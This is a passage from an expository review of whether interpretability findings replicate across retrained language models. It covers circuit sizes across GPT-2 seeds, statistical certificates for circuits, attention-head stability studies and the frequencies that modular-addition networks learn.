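| Model | Task accuracy | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Size at 0.9 | Size at 0.95 | Smallest set at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 99.6% | 0.072 | 0.466 | 0.905 | 3 | 4 | 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 0.423 | 0.963 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.4, 10.10 |
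| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 0.375 | 0.907 | 0.992 | 2 | 3 | 8.0, 10.7 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 0.477 | 0.975 | 0.999 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 10.5 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 0.314 | 0.905 | 0.990 | 2 | 3 | 8.6, 10.0 |
| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 0.290 | 0.956 | 0.997 | 2 | 2 | 8.7, 9.0 |

At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 Small needs three heads and each of the Stanford models needs two. At 0.95, models that differ only in their seed need two or three. (The four heads for GPT-2 Small are the best among its 14, since nobody tested larger sets of the other heads.)

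GPT-2 Small differs from the five Stanford models in more than its seed, so the gap between it and them is not evidence about seeds. OpenAI trained GPT-2 Small on its own collection of web pages, while the Stanford team used OpenWebText, a public imitation of that collection. The Stanford models also scale their attention scores differently in each layer. Only the Stanford models are retrained networks in the strict sense.

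These sizes are exact for the 2,048 prompt pairs but less certain for prompts in general. In three of the six models, the smallest set's success rate exceeds 0.9 by 0.007 or less, and the standard error of a success rate near 0.9 on 2,048 pairs is about 0.006. With another sample of prompts, the circuit size of any of these three models could easily increase by one head. The sizes are much more certain at any threshold from 0.6 to 0.85, where GPT-2 Small needs three heads and every Stanford model needs two.

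Whether the seeds differ in circuit size depends on the threshold. In the same columns, all five retrained models have a circuit size of two at every threshold from 0.48 to 0.90. Their best pairs have success rates from 0.905 to 0.975, so at thresholds between about 0.91 and 0.97, some models need two heads and others three.

The claim that particular heads carry the answer does not hold across retrained models. Seeds 81 and 777 both use head 8.7, but with 12 heads per layer, chance alone would produce a match in layer 8 among five models about 62% of the time. Each retrained model's pair does have one head in layer 8 and one in layer 9 or 10, where GPT-2 Small has S-inhibition heads and name movers. The retrained models may therefore divide the work similarly, although a head's layer does not establish what it does.

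GPT-2 Small's three heads are all S-inhibition heads, and the published circuit has four heads of this type. GPT-2 Small may use several heads for a function that the other models perform with fewer. He and colleagues conclude that equally accurate networks implement different circuits. This is right at the level of components, but two networks could run the same algorithm with circuits of different sizes.

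### A number that can jump

He and colleagues also trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to track whether the number of 1s in a sequence so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, ten networks needed two units to carry this information, nineteen needed three and one needed four. They calculated the success rate of every set of units over all 512 possible combinations of inputs, so sampling noise can't explain the differences.

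A threshold can still make a tiny change look large. He et al. followed the straight line between one network's weights after 100 training steps and its weights after 200. They report that the best set of up to three units had a success rate of about 0.8999 at 29.3% of the way along the line and 0.9001 at 29.5%. The circuit size dropped from four to three between those points, although the network had barely changed.

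The same thing happened in the language model with seed 21. Over the second half of training, its accuracy on the task stayed between 98.5% and 99.2%.

| Training steps | Best pair's success rate | Circuit size at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.958 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 0.937 | 3 |
| 300,000 | 0.944 | 3 |
| 350,000 | 0.940 | 3 |
| 400,000 | 0.963 | 2 |

The success rate moved by less than 0.03, but someone who saw only the last column might think the model had reorganised its circuit twice. Reporting the best success rate for each number of heads avoids this problem, because those rates change gradually when the weights do. The researchers searched only the final model's 14 heads at the earlier checkpoints, so they may also have missed a better pair.

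### Guarding against lucky sets

In a larger model, nobody can test every set of heads on every prompt, so researchers usually estimate success rates on a batch of prompts and check whether any set clears the threshold. With hundreds of candidate sets, the highest estimate is often high by chance. He et al. tested this method on claims that were false by half a percentage point. It accepted them 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

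Their alternative, the witness certificate, works like a series of bets. Suppose the threshold is 0.9 and one bets that a set's true success rate is 0.963. The stake starts at 1. Each success multiplies it by 0.963/0.9 = 1.07, and each failure multiplies it by 0.037/0.1 = 0.37. If the true rate is exactly 0.9, the average multiplier is

$$0.9\times1.07+0.1\times0.37=1,$$

so the stake does not grow on average. If the true rate is lower, it tends to shrink. A stake like this has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

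The certificate assigns a stake to every candidate set of heads. When the average stake reaches 20, it accepts the claim that some set of at most k heads clears the threshold. If the claim is false, no stake is expected to grow, so the chance of ever accepting it is at most 5%. This limit holds however long the researchers continue and whichever set they test next.

One good set, the witness, is enough to raise the average stake. With 106 candidates, the witness's stake has to reach 2,120 to bring the average to 20 if the others contribute nothing. For seed 21's best pair, which has a rate of 0.963, that would take about 270 tests. The actual certificate needed a median of 528 because neither the pair nor its rate is known in advance.

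It needed 93,916 for GPT-2 Small, whose best three heads barely clear the threshold. With a 5% error limit, the average number of tests can't be lower than

$$\frac{\ln 20}{\mathrm{KL}(\mu_S,\tau)}\approx\frac{2\tau(1-\tau)\ln 20}{(\mu_S-\tau)^2},$$

where KL is the divergence between a success rate of μ_S and one of τ. At a threshold of 0.9, this is about 200 tests for a set that clears it by 0.05 and about 22,000 for one that clears it by 0.005.

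The certificate accepted no false claims in 3,600 trials on the language models. In the hardest case for the recurrent networks, with all 42 candidates exactly at the threshold, it accepted the claim in 1.4% of 50,000 trials.

He and colleagues then applied the method to newer models without exact tables. Three models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family were at least 99.9% accurate at naming a country's capital. The models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters needed exactly three heads, and the one with 1.5 billion needed exactly two. In each of the two models that needed three, it took 100 tests to show that three heads are enough and between 114,000 and 331,000 to show that no pair is, because that means ruling out every pair. These models differ in size as well as seed, so the results don't show how much retraining alone would change.

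### Different circuits from one network

Most circuit studies don't search for a smallest set. They score thousands of connections between components on a batch of prompts and keep the highest-scoring ones, which is much noisier. The average overlap of 0.56 that Méloux and colleagues found with resampled prompts hides wide variation between models and tasks. For the indirect-object task, the average Jaccard index was:

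| Model | Resampled prompts | Newly generated prompts | Reworded prompts | Circuit error, resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model. The Llama circuits from resampled prompts had an error of about two-thirds, so their low overlap is weak evidence about how the model does the task. The circuits can also be very small, with between 3 and 12 connections when Méloux and colleagues varied the method's settings on the instruction-tuned model. Replacing one connection in a circuit of seven lowers the Jaccard index from 1 to 0.75.

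Resampled prompts gave less stable circuits than new ones, which is odd because resampling imitates the variation between new datasets of the same size. Something else, perhaps the number of prompts, probably differed too. A baseline from within one network is therefore useful only if it uses exactly the same procedure as the comparison between seeds.

The choice of method matters even more. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran two automated circuit-finding methods on five language models and six tasks, including the indirect-object task. The two methods' circuits for the same task in the same model overlapped by only 0.23 on average, while one method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

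That second number complicates comparisons between networks. The circuits consisted of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and many of the same MLP blocks appeared in circuits for different tasks. With the method that gave the 0.56, ablating another task's circuit did almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Two seeds could therefore have similar circuits for a task just because both circuits contain components that the model needs for every task. The overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks is a useful control for this.

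Circuits made of individual MLP neurons had the opposite problem. They were much more specific to their task, but neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half of a task's prompts made up only about 4% of a typical prompt's circuit. A finding about individual neurons therefore often fails to hold for another prompt, and is even less likely to hold in another network.

### When several circuits are valid

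Some of this variation may come from non-identifiability rather than noise, meaning that one network contains several equally valid circuits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each candidate circuit in this network with everything else deleted, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

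They then looked for ways to read the units in each circuit as logic gates, such as AND or OR, that were consistent with the activations. Each circuit had 536 consistent readings on average. Starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network was no more decisive. They tried two different algorithms for XOR and found both in the same network, with 159 perfect matches between the algorithms' variables and groups of units.

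As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

These counts probably exaggerate the disagreement. Adding a harmless connection to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit, so many of the 85 may be close variants. Méloux and colleagues say that preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation in their experiments. In the GPT-2 models, though, a similar rule picked out one set of heads. Exactly one pair out of 10,296 cleared 0.9 in each of the five retrained models, and only one set of three among GPT-2 Small's 14 heads did. Uniqueness seems to depend on the network and on how strict the test is, so it has to be checked case by case.

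### Consensus circuits and certified circuits

Some connections tend to recur even when circuits vary. Méloux and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on the task of choosing a later year, varying the prompts and several settings at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections appeared in any of the 330 circuits, and seven appeared in more than 80% of them. Two recent methods try to separate recurring connections from the rest.

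*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) varies the cutoffs that decide which components and connections to keep. It takes a graph of how features influence one another on one prompt and prunes it several times, each time with a different pair of cutoffs. The connections that survive every pruning form the consensus circuit. Those that survive at least half of the prunings, but not all, count as possible alternatives, and the rest count as noise.

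If the pairs of cutoffs simply run from lenient to strict, each version contains the next, and the consensus is just the strictest version. Parekh avoided this by combining a strict cutoff for components with a lenient one for connections, and vice versa. With nine such combinations on 50 factual prompts, the consensus matched one of the versions on only eight prompts. The consensus kept about 81% of the total influence in the graph.

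On 20 prompts, Parekh replaced the activations of the consensus circuit's components with those from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the prediction 57% as far as replacing every component that appeared in any version of the circuit. Replacing the same number of random components shifted it 20% as far. So the consensus contains components that affect the prediction. But all the versions come from one graph of one network on one prompt, so taking their consensus only removes the effect of the cutoffs.

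Certified circuits deal with the choice of prompts. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, wrap an existing discovery method in three steps:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability p, and run the method on those that remain. Repeat this 1,000 times.
2. Include a connection if it appears in more than a share q of the runs, such as 95%, with an allowance for sampling error.
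3. Exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision. Undecided connections stay out of the circuit.

The certificate guarantees, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing up to r prompts will not reverse a decision, where

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-q)}{\log p}\right\rfloor.$$

If someone replaces r prompts, a random deletion removes all of them with probability pʳ, and the method then runs on the same data as before. The share of runs that include a connection can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. Requiring that share to stay above one half gives the formula.

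With p = 0.6 and q = 0.95, the guarantee covers only one changed prompt. Raising p to 0.99 extends it to 59, but each run then uses only about 1% of the prompts, so the dataset has to be large.

On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 Small, the certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the connections, while the ordinary method needed 30%. On a new, harder kind of prompt, the certified circuit was 91% accurate, compared with 85% for the ordinary method. This suggests that many of the unstable connections were unnecessary. But stability doesn't make a circuit correct, because a method that always picks the same irrelevant component would get a certificate for that component.

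Anani and colleagues also report that certified circuits are stable across random seeds. They varied the seed of the certification procedure and reran it on the same network, so the result eases concerns about measurement noise but doesn't show that a network trained from another seed would have the same circuit.

### Different circuits, same computation

The overlap between two circuits can also be misleading when their differences are systematic. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Given a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C", the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens either from one of four frequency bands, ranging from rare to common in the training data, or from a mixture of all frequencies. For each of these five conditions, they extracted three circuits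 in each model, 75 in total.

The circuits differed between bands, and those for rare tokens were consistently larger. Still, the models seem to copy rare and common tokens by largely the same mechanism. Connections found in only one band's circuits also helped with tokens from the other bands, and in every model except the smallest, a core shared by most of the bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions between bands also worked, so the models seem to represent rare and common tokens in compatible ways.

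To check that their tests could have found a difference if one existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules, copying from the prompt and recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of these models used different groups of components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in those models. On the copying task, the tests could reliably detect advantages of about one to three percentage points, so smaller differences between the bands remain possible.

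The result also depends on how the circuit is run. A common shortcut keeps every outgoing connection from each component in the circuit, including those the discovery method excluded. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Two circuits can therefore both seem to work even if their selected connections would not be enough on their own.

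All these comparisons were within single networks, where researchers can run the circuit from one condition on prompts from another. They can't simply run seed 21's pair of heads inside seed 49, because the two models' heads and residual streams use different coordinates. The closest substitute is to work out what each head does in its own model and check whether the roles match, since circuit size alone doesn't show this.

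## Attention heads across many retrainings

The easiest way to describe what a head does is by its attention pattern, which shows, for each token in a prompt, the share of attention the head gives to that token and to each earlier one. Reordering the heads or rotating the residual stream doesn't change the patterns, so researchers can compare them directly across retrained networks, as they do with saliency maps.

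Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared attention-head patterns across 1,210 small language models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four configurations varied in the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether they included MLPs, and which of two optimisers (the algorithms that update the weights) they used. The researchers trained each of these 50 times from different seeds, on 2 billion tokens of web text. They also trained the 12-layer GPT-2 Small architecture five times with each optimiser, on 9 billion tokens.

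### Scoring a head

The stability score measures how closely other networks reproduce a head's attention pattern:

1. Choose one network as the anchor, and one of its heads. Run the same 100 prompts through the anchor and another network.
2. For each prompt, compute the cosine similarity between the head's pattern and the pattern of every head in the same layer of the other network. Identical patterns score 1, and patterns that never attend to the same token score 0.
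3. Average over the prompts and keep the score of the best match.
4. Repeat this for all the other networks and average the results.

With N networks, m as the anchor, P as the set of prompts and A as the attention pattern, the score of head h is

$$S_h=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n\neq m}\ \max_j\ \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\cos\big(A_h^m(p),A_j^n(p)\big).$$

Suppose the anchor network and a retrained network have two heads each, and the prompt has three tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. In the anchor, head 1 attends to the previous token and head 2 to the current token. In the retrained network, head 1 attends mostly to the current token, and head 2 spreads its attention evenly.

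| Head | Attention from token 2 | Attention from token 3 | Similarity to anchor head 1 | Similarity to anchor head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Anchor 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Retrained 1 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Retrained 2 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Anchor head 2 scores 0.98, and its match attends in nearly the same way. Anchor head 1 scores 0.78 even though the retrained network has no previous-token head, and its best match is the head that spreads its attention evenly. If a third network had an exact copy of anchor head 1, the head's score would rise to 0.89, the average of 0.78 and 1.

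Averaging over networks can also hide differences between them. A score of 0.70 could mean that every network has a loosely similar head, or that 40% of networks have an exact copy and the best match in each of the others scores 0.5.

### Less stable in the middle

In an 8-layer model, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then was higher again in the last layers. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was 40% to 80% of the way up. Each curve compares one anchor model with the other models in the same configuration, so an unusual anchor could distort it, but the dip appeared across the deeper configurations.

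Heads were more stable in models trained with AdamW than in those trained with Adam, a standard optimiser. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The gain was clear in the 8- and 12-layer models with MLPs and in all the models without MLPs, but small in shallow models with MLPs. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was nearly the same with both optimisers.

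Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because heads tended to be less stable in layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends. In the 8- and 12-layer configurations, the correlation between a layer's stability and the size of its query weights ranged from −0.84 to −0.03. Each correlation is calculated from only 8 or 12 layers, so the wide range isn't surprising.

### How alike unrelated heads look

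A score of 0.70 means little without a baseline score for unrelated heads, which the paper doesn't give. In the three-token example, a head with no counterpart still scored 0.78.

That baseline depends on the length of the prompt. For a prompt of n tokens, the similarity between a previous-token head and one that spreads its attention evenly is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n}{n}},$$

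which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as they lengthened the prompts from 5 to 50 words. They attribute this to the greater variety of interactions between tokens in longer prompts, but some of the fall could come from the lower baseline.

Taking the best match raises the similarity expected by chance. Suppose similarities between unrelated heads are normally distributed with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. The best of 8 candidates would then average 0.71, and the best of 16 would average 0.76. With these invented numbers, a best-match score of 0.70 in an 8-head layer would be no better than chance.

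One of the paper's checks suggests that the real matches are not pure chance. When a head could match any head in any layer of the other network, the scores rose only slightly. In the invented example, by contrast, going from 8 candidates to 64 would raise the average best match from 0.71 to about 0.85. Most of the best matches also came from a similar layer, although heads in the middle layers matched heads in neighbouring layers more often.

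This shows that heads at the same depth resemble one another across networks, but not that individual heads recur. Bali and colleagues found that, within a single network, heads in the early and late layers were the most alike and those in the middle were the most distinct. A layer could therefore score highly simply because its heads are interchangeable. *Attention Head Labels*, a page of online notes on interpreting heads, recommends checking whether an apparent grouping of heads remains after controlling for their layer.

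A fairer baseline would be each head's similarity to its closest match among the other heads in the same layer of the same network. If its closest match in the retrained networks is no more similar than that, the head has not recurred as an individual head.

The AdamW result also needs this check. Shrinking the query and key weights tends to make attention more even, and even patterns look alike whichever tokens the heads attend to most. For example, suppose two heads each attend most to a different one of ten tokens and spread the rest of their attention evenly. Their similarity is 0.03 if each gives its top token 90% of its attention, but 0.66 if each gives it 30%. More even attention may therefore explain some of AdamW's apparent benefit, as well as the correlation with query weights.

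### Same pattern, different effect

An attention pattern shows where a head reads from but not what it writes, which depends on separate weights. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes copy-suppression heads, which attend to earlier words, as name movers do, but make the model less likely to repeat them. The two kinds of head could have the same pattern on a prompt, and they would then count as a perfect match under the stability score.

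Attention heads of the same kind can affect a task differently in different models. In GPT-2 Small, copy-suppression heads worsen performance on the indirect-object task by lowering the probability of the correct name, while in the Pythia models they improve it by lowering the probability of the wrong one.

Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero, measured the rise in perplexity, and correlated this rise with the heads' stability within each layer. The correlations were small and noisy, but became more negative in later layers. They conclude that unstable heads in later layers matter more than other heads in the same layer.

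That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few heads. In a layer with 8 heads, a correlation must be beyond about ±0.71 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with 16 heads, beyond about ±0.50. The plain-language summary of *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML limits the claim to "some deeper layers", which fits the evidence better.

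The paper also reports that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. The researchers measured the stream's stability with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which checks whether inputs that produce similar activations in one network also do so in another. CKA ignores rotations, so it suits comparing retrained networks. But a CKA value and a best-match cosine are on different scales, and the paper warns that CKA can mislead. All the networks read the same text, and their residual streams start from the same tokens, which could produce some agreement before the heads contribute anything. Applying CKA to the heads' outputs as well would give a fairer comparison.

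The result is still plausible because different sets of heads can write similar information. A claim about the information available at some layer may therefore survive retraining better than a claim about which head supplied it.

### Similar times, different layers

One can also choose a kind of head in advance and look for it in each network, instead of comparing whole patterns. Trott, whose axes of correspondence separate what a head does from where it is and when it appears, did this for heads that attend to the previous token. He ran sentences from ten English stories through nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. He scored each head by the average share of a token's attention that went to the token just before it, then followed the highest-scoring head through training.

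In every model, these heads emerged at around 1,000 training steps, after about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the seeds and sizes explained 95% of the variance. The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, they usually appeared in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed, and their positions showed little consistency across model sizes.

The timing of heads looks more consistent than their position partly because the checkpoints are far apart. Pythia's developers saved checkpoints at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000, so two heads that appeared at steps 1,100 and 1,900 would seem to appear together. Trott also found that the curves of two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. But any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly.

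Larger models had slightly earlier and stronger previous-token heads. This may be a real effect of size, but larger models also have more heads, with 384 in the largest and 24 in the smallest. The highest score among 384 heads will tend to be higher than the highest among 24, even if the typical head is no different.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model interpret ambiguous words. "Lamb" is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb", so a useful head might attend from "lamb" to the word before it. They tested Pythia-14M at all 154 checkpoints, in the main release and nine other seeds. In all nine, the largest rise in attention to the helpful word came between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to it most was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and layer 4 in the rest.

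"Layer 3" is too precise a claim for Pythia-14M because the head's exact layer does not generalise across seeds, but the head is near the middle of the model in every seed. That position isn't arbitrary. The model has six layers, and if each seed's head were equally likely to appear in any of them, the chance of all nine landing in the same two neighbouring layers would be about 1 in 4,000.

The two studies are not independent evidence, because the helpful word always came just before the ambiguous one, so the same heads could account for both results. Rivière and Trott checked for this in the main release by putting words between the two, as in "friendly sort of lamb". One of the two main heads switched its attention to "of", as a previous-token head would, while the other still attended to "friendly". Neither worked reliably when the helpful word was a verb.

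Switching off the two heads' ability to direct their attention made the model worse at separating the meanings, more so than switching it off in two other heads in that layer. This is evidence that the two heads help separate the meanings in the main release. For the other nine seeds, the evidence is the timing and location of the attention patterns, so it is less certain that their heads have the same function.

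### Three possible induction circuits

Differences in initial weights could explain why the same kind of head appears in different layers. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied this using a transformer small enough to have only three possible induction circuits.

An induction circuit needs two heads in different layers. The first attends to the previous token and records it at the current position. The second uses these records to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. In a model with three layers and one head per layer, the pair can be in layers 1 and 2, layers 1 and 3, or layers 2 and 3.

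Musat and colleagues first proved that, under idealised conditions, training that starts in a certain small subspace of the weights never leaves it. Each direction in this subspace corresponds to a simple operation, such as attending to the previous position. For the experiment, they restricted training to the seven directions that make up the three circuits. They gave two of these a random initial strength and set the other five to zero:

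- β, which lets layer 2 search the record written by layer 1. It belongs to the circuit in layers 1 and 2.
- β″, which lets layer 3 search the record written by layer 2. It belongs to the circuit in layers 2 and 3.

After each of several thousand runs, they tested each circuit alone and counted the one with the lowest loss as the winner.

| Winning circuit | Initial strengths that favoured it |
|---|---|
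| Layers 1 and 2 | Large β and large β″ |
| Layers 1 and 3 | Larger β |
| Layers 2 and 3 | Large β″ |

The circuit in layers 2 and 3 wins when its own parts start out strong, as one would expect. The other two circuits also depend on parts outside them. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefits from a larger β, and the circuit in layers 1 and 2 needs a large β″.

Musat and colleagues tentatively explain this by how the circuits interact. The two that start in layer 1 share its previous-token step, so training one partly trains the other. The circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs layer 2 to do a different job, and competes with both. They suggest that a large β″ helps the circuit in layers 1 and 2 indirectly, by strengthening the circuit in layers 2 and 3, which suppresses the one in layers 1 and 3. This account fits the training curves they show.

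A sharp boundary separated the initial weights that led to the circuit in layers 2 and 3 from those that led to the other two circuits. Near that boundary, a tiny change in the initial weights moves the whole circuit to different layers, while the algorithm stays the same. Kwok and colleagues' perturbed image classifiers were similarly sensitive at the start of training, but those runs seemed to end with different functions.

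The experiment shows that initial weights can determine where a circuit forms, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary language models. Those models have many heads per layer, their initial weights lie outside the special subspace, and they can learn the weights that were fixed in this model.

A second result from the same paper suggests what might determine the timing. A model can often predict the next word from memorised pairs, such as "Alan" followed by "Turing". Let f_r be the share of predictions that follow a token too rare to memorise, and f_v the share of the remaining cases in which the usual partner is wrong. For a two-layer model that has already memorised the usual pairs, Musat and colleagues prove that the gradient towards an induction circuit shrinks to approximately a fraction

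$$f_r+(1-f_r)f_v$$

of its former size. If f_r is 0.1 and f_v is 0.2, only 28% of the gradient remains, and the circuit forms later. Repetition has the opposite effect. In a long context, if the relevant pair appears twice instead of once, the gradient is about twice as large.

These quantities depend on the text rather than the seed, which could explain why heads appear at similar times but in different layers across Pythia seeds. The link is speculative because the theorem covers only a very small model, and because Pythia seeds also share a training schedule that could determine the timing by itself.

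### Roles that outlast their heads

One head can also take over another's role during a single training run. In Pythia-14M, Rivière and Trott found that switching off one layer-3 head did the most harm early in training, while switching off another did the most harm later. They call this "passing the baton".

Tigges and colleagues had seen such handovers in 2024, when they followed circuits through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 started acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main successor head, which responds to an item such as "11" by promoting "12". It lost this behaviour late in training, just as head 11.0 was developing it. The model's performance stayed roughly stable throughout.

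To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the researchers tested the three stages of the indirect-object circuit separately. They grouped copy-suppression heads with the name movers in the last stage. At each checkpoint, they identified the heads filling each role, then scored each stage by dividing the effect of ablating those heads by the effect of ablating everything that could feed the same stage. For example, if removing the S-inhibition heads' input to the name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name by 3, and removing all the name movers' inputs lowered it by 5, the score would be 60%.

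In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last stage. Once the circuit had formed, they stayed fairly steady, even when heads changed roles. A description of the circuit by head number would have needed revision during training, while a description by role would have remained mostly correct.

However, the scores don't rule out other mechanisms. A score of 60% means that other components supply a good part of that stage's input, and these could change without lowering the score much. The tests also looked only for the stages found in the finished model, so they could miss another mechanism that was active earlier. The larger models used duplicate-token heads, one of the kinds of head that detect the repeated name, but the 160-million-parameter model did not.

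Tigges and colleagues also measured how much the circuits' full lists of components overlapped between checkpoints. The lists fluctuated, especially in the smaller models. Some of this fluctuation is probably measurement noise, because they found the circuits with an automated method that Méloux and colleagues later tested, and its results varied considerably even when the network stayed fixed. The handovers between individual heads are better evidence of real change, because they show up in how the heads behave.

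All of this happened within single training runs, so it doesn't establish that retrained networks would use the same algorithm. The four tasks in the study were also simple enough for small models, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks might allow more varied algorithms.

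## Modular addition: one task, many trained networks

It is easier to tell whether retrained networks share an algorithm when researchers can write the whole algorithm down. The best-studied such task is addition modulo a prime p, which means adding two numbers, dividing by p and keeping the remainder. Modulo 113, for example, 100 + 20 is 7. There are only p² possible pairs of inputs, so researchers can test a network on all of them.

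### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the sums modulo 113 and worked out from its weights how it adds. The network treats numbers as angles. Take a whole number k, called a frequency, and let w = 2πk/p, so that adding 1 to a number turns it by k/p of a full circle. The algorithm has four steps:

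1. Represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b in the same way.
2. Combine these into cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), using identities such as cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is the right answer.
4. Add up the scores from a few frequencies.

Frequencies k and p − k give the same scores, so there are only 56 different ones for p = 113.

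Suppose p is 7 and the network has to add 3 and 5. The right answer is 1, and the scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | −0.90 |
| Both | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |

With either frequency alone, the right answer leads by 0.38. The wrong answers that score highest are different for the two frequencies, so adding the frequencies together increases the lead to 1.60. For p = 113, a single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015, so a network benefits from using several.

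The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses five frequencies. A sum of waves at those frequencies explained 95% of the variance in its scores. Removing any one of the five from the scores raised the loss significantly, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70%.

The network had memorised its training sums after about 1,400 passes through the data, but it could not answer other sums until around the 10,000th. The addition circuit that carries out this algorithm formed gradually between those two points, while the training loss stayed flat.

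Two weight settings with nearly the same training loss can work in very different ways. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 small networks to add modulo 31. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, each network got every training sum right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, yet its accuracy on new sums rose from zero to over 90%. Their optimiser takes fixed-length steps however small the gradient is, which may make such hidden changes more likely than usual. Still, researchers comparing two networks' algorithms on this task should first check that the networks match in accuracy on new sums as well as in training loss.

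### Five seeds, five sets of frequencies

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks with the same recipe and other seeds. All four use the same algorithm, but with different frequencies:

| Network | Frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Three frequencies (31, 42 and 52) each appear in two networks. Random choices from the 56 frequencies would give about 2.8 such repeats on average, so this overlap is what chance would produce.

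The task doesn't favour any frequency. If every number is multiplied by the same nonzero u, modulo p, correct sums stay correct, because u(a + b) = ua + ub. But if a network with frequency k receives ux in place of x, it turns by uk/p of a circle for each step in x, so its frequency becomes uk. When p is prime, some u converts any nonzero frequency to any other. So if the starting weights and the choice of training sums don't favour particular numbers, every nonzero frequency is equally likely.

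The argument fails when the modulus isn't prime. Modulo 66, no reversible multiplication turns frequency 11 into frequency 1, because 11 shares a factor with 66. Training can therefore favour some frequencies over others. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, found that networks trained modulo 66 favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66.

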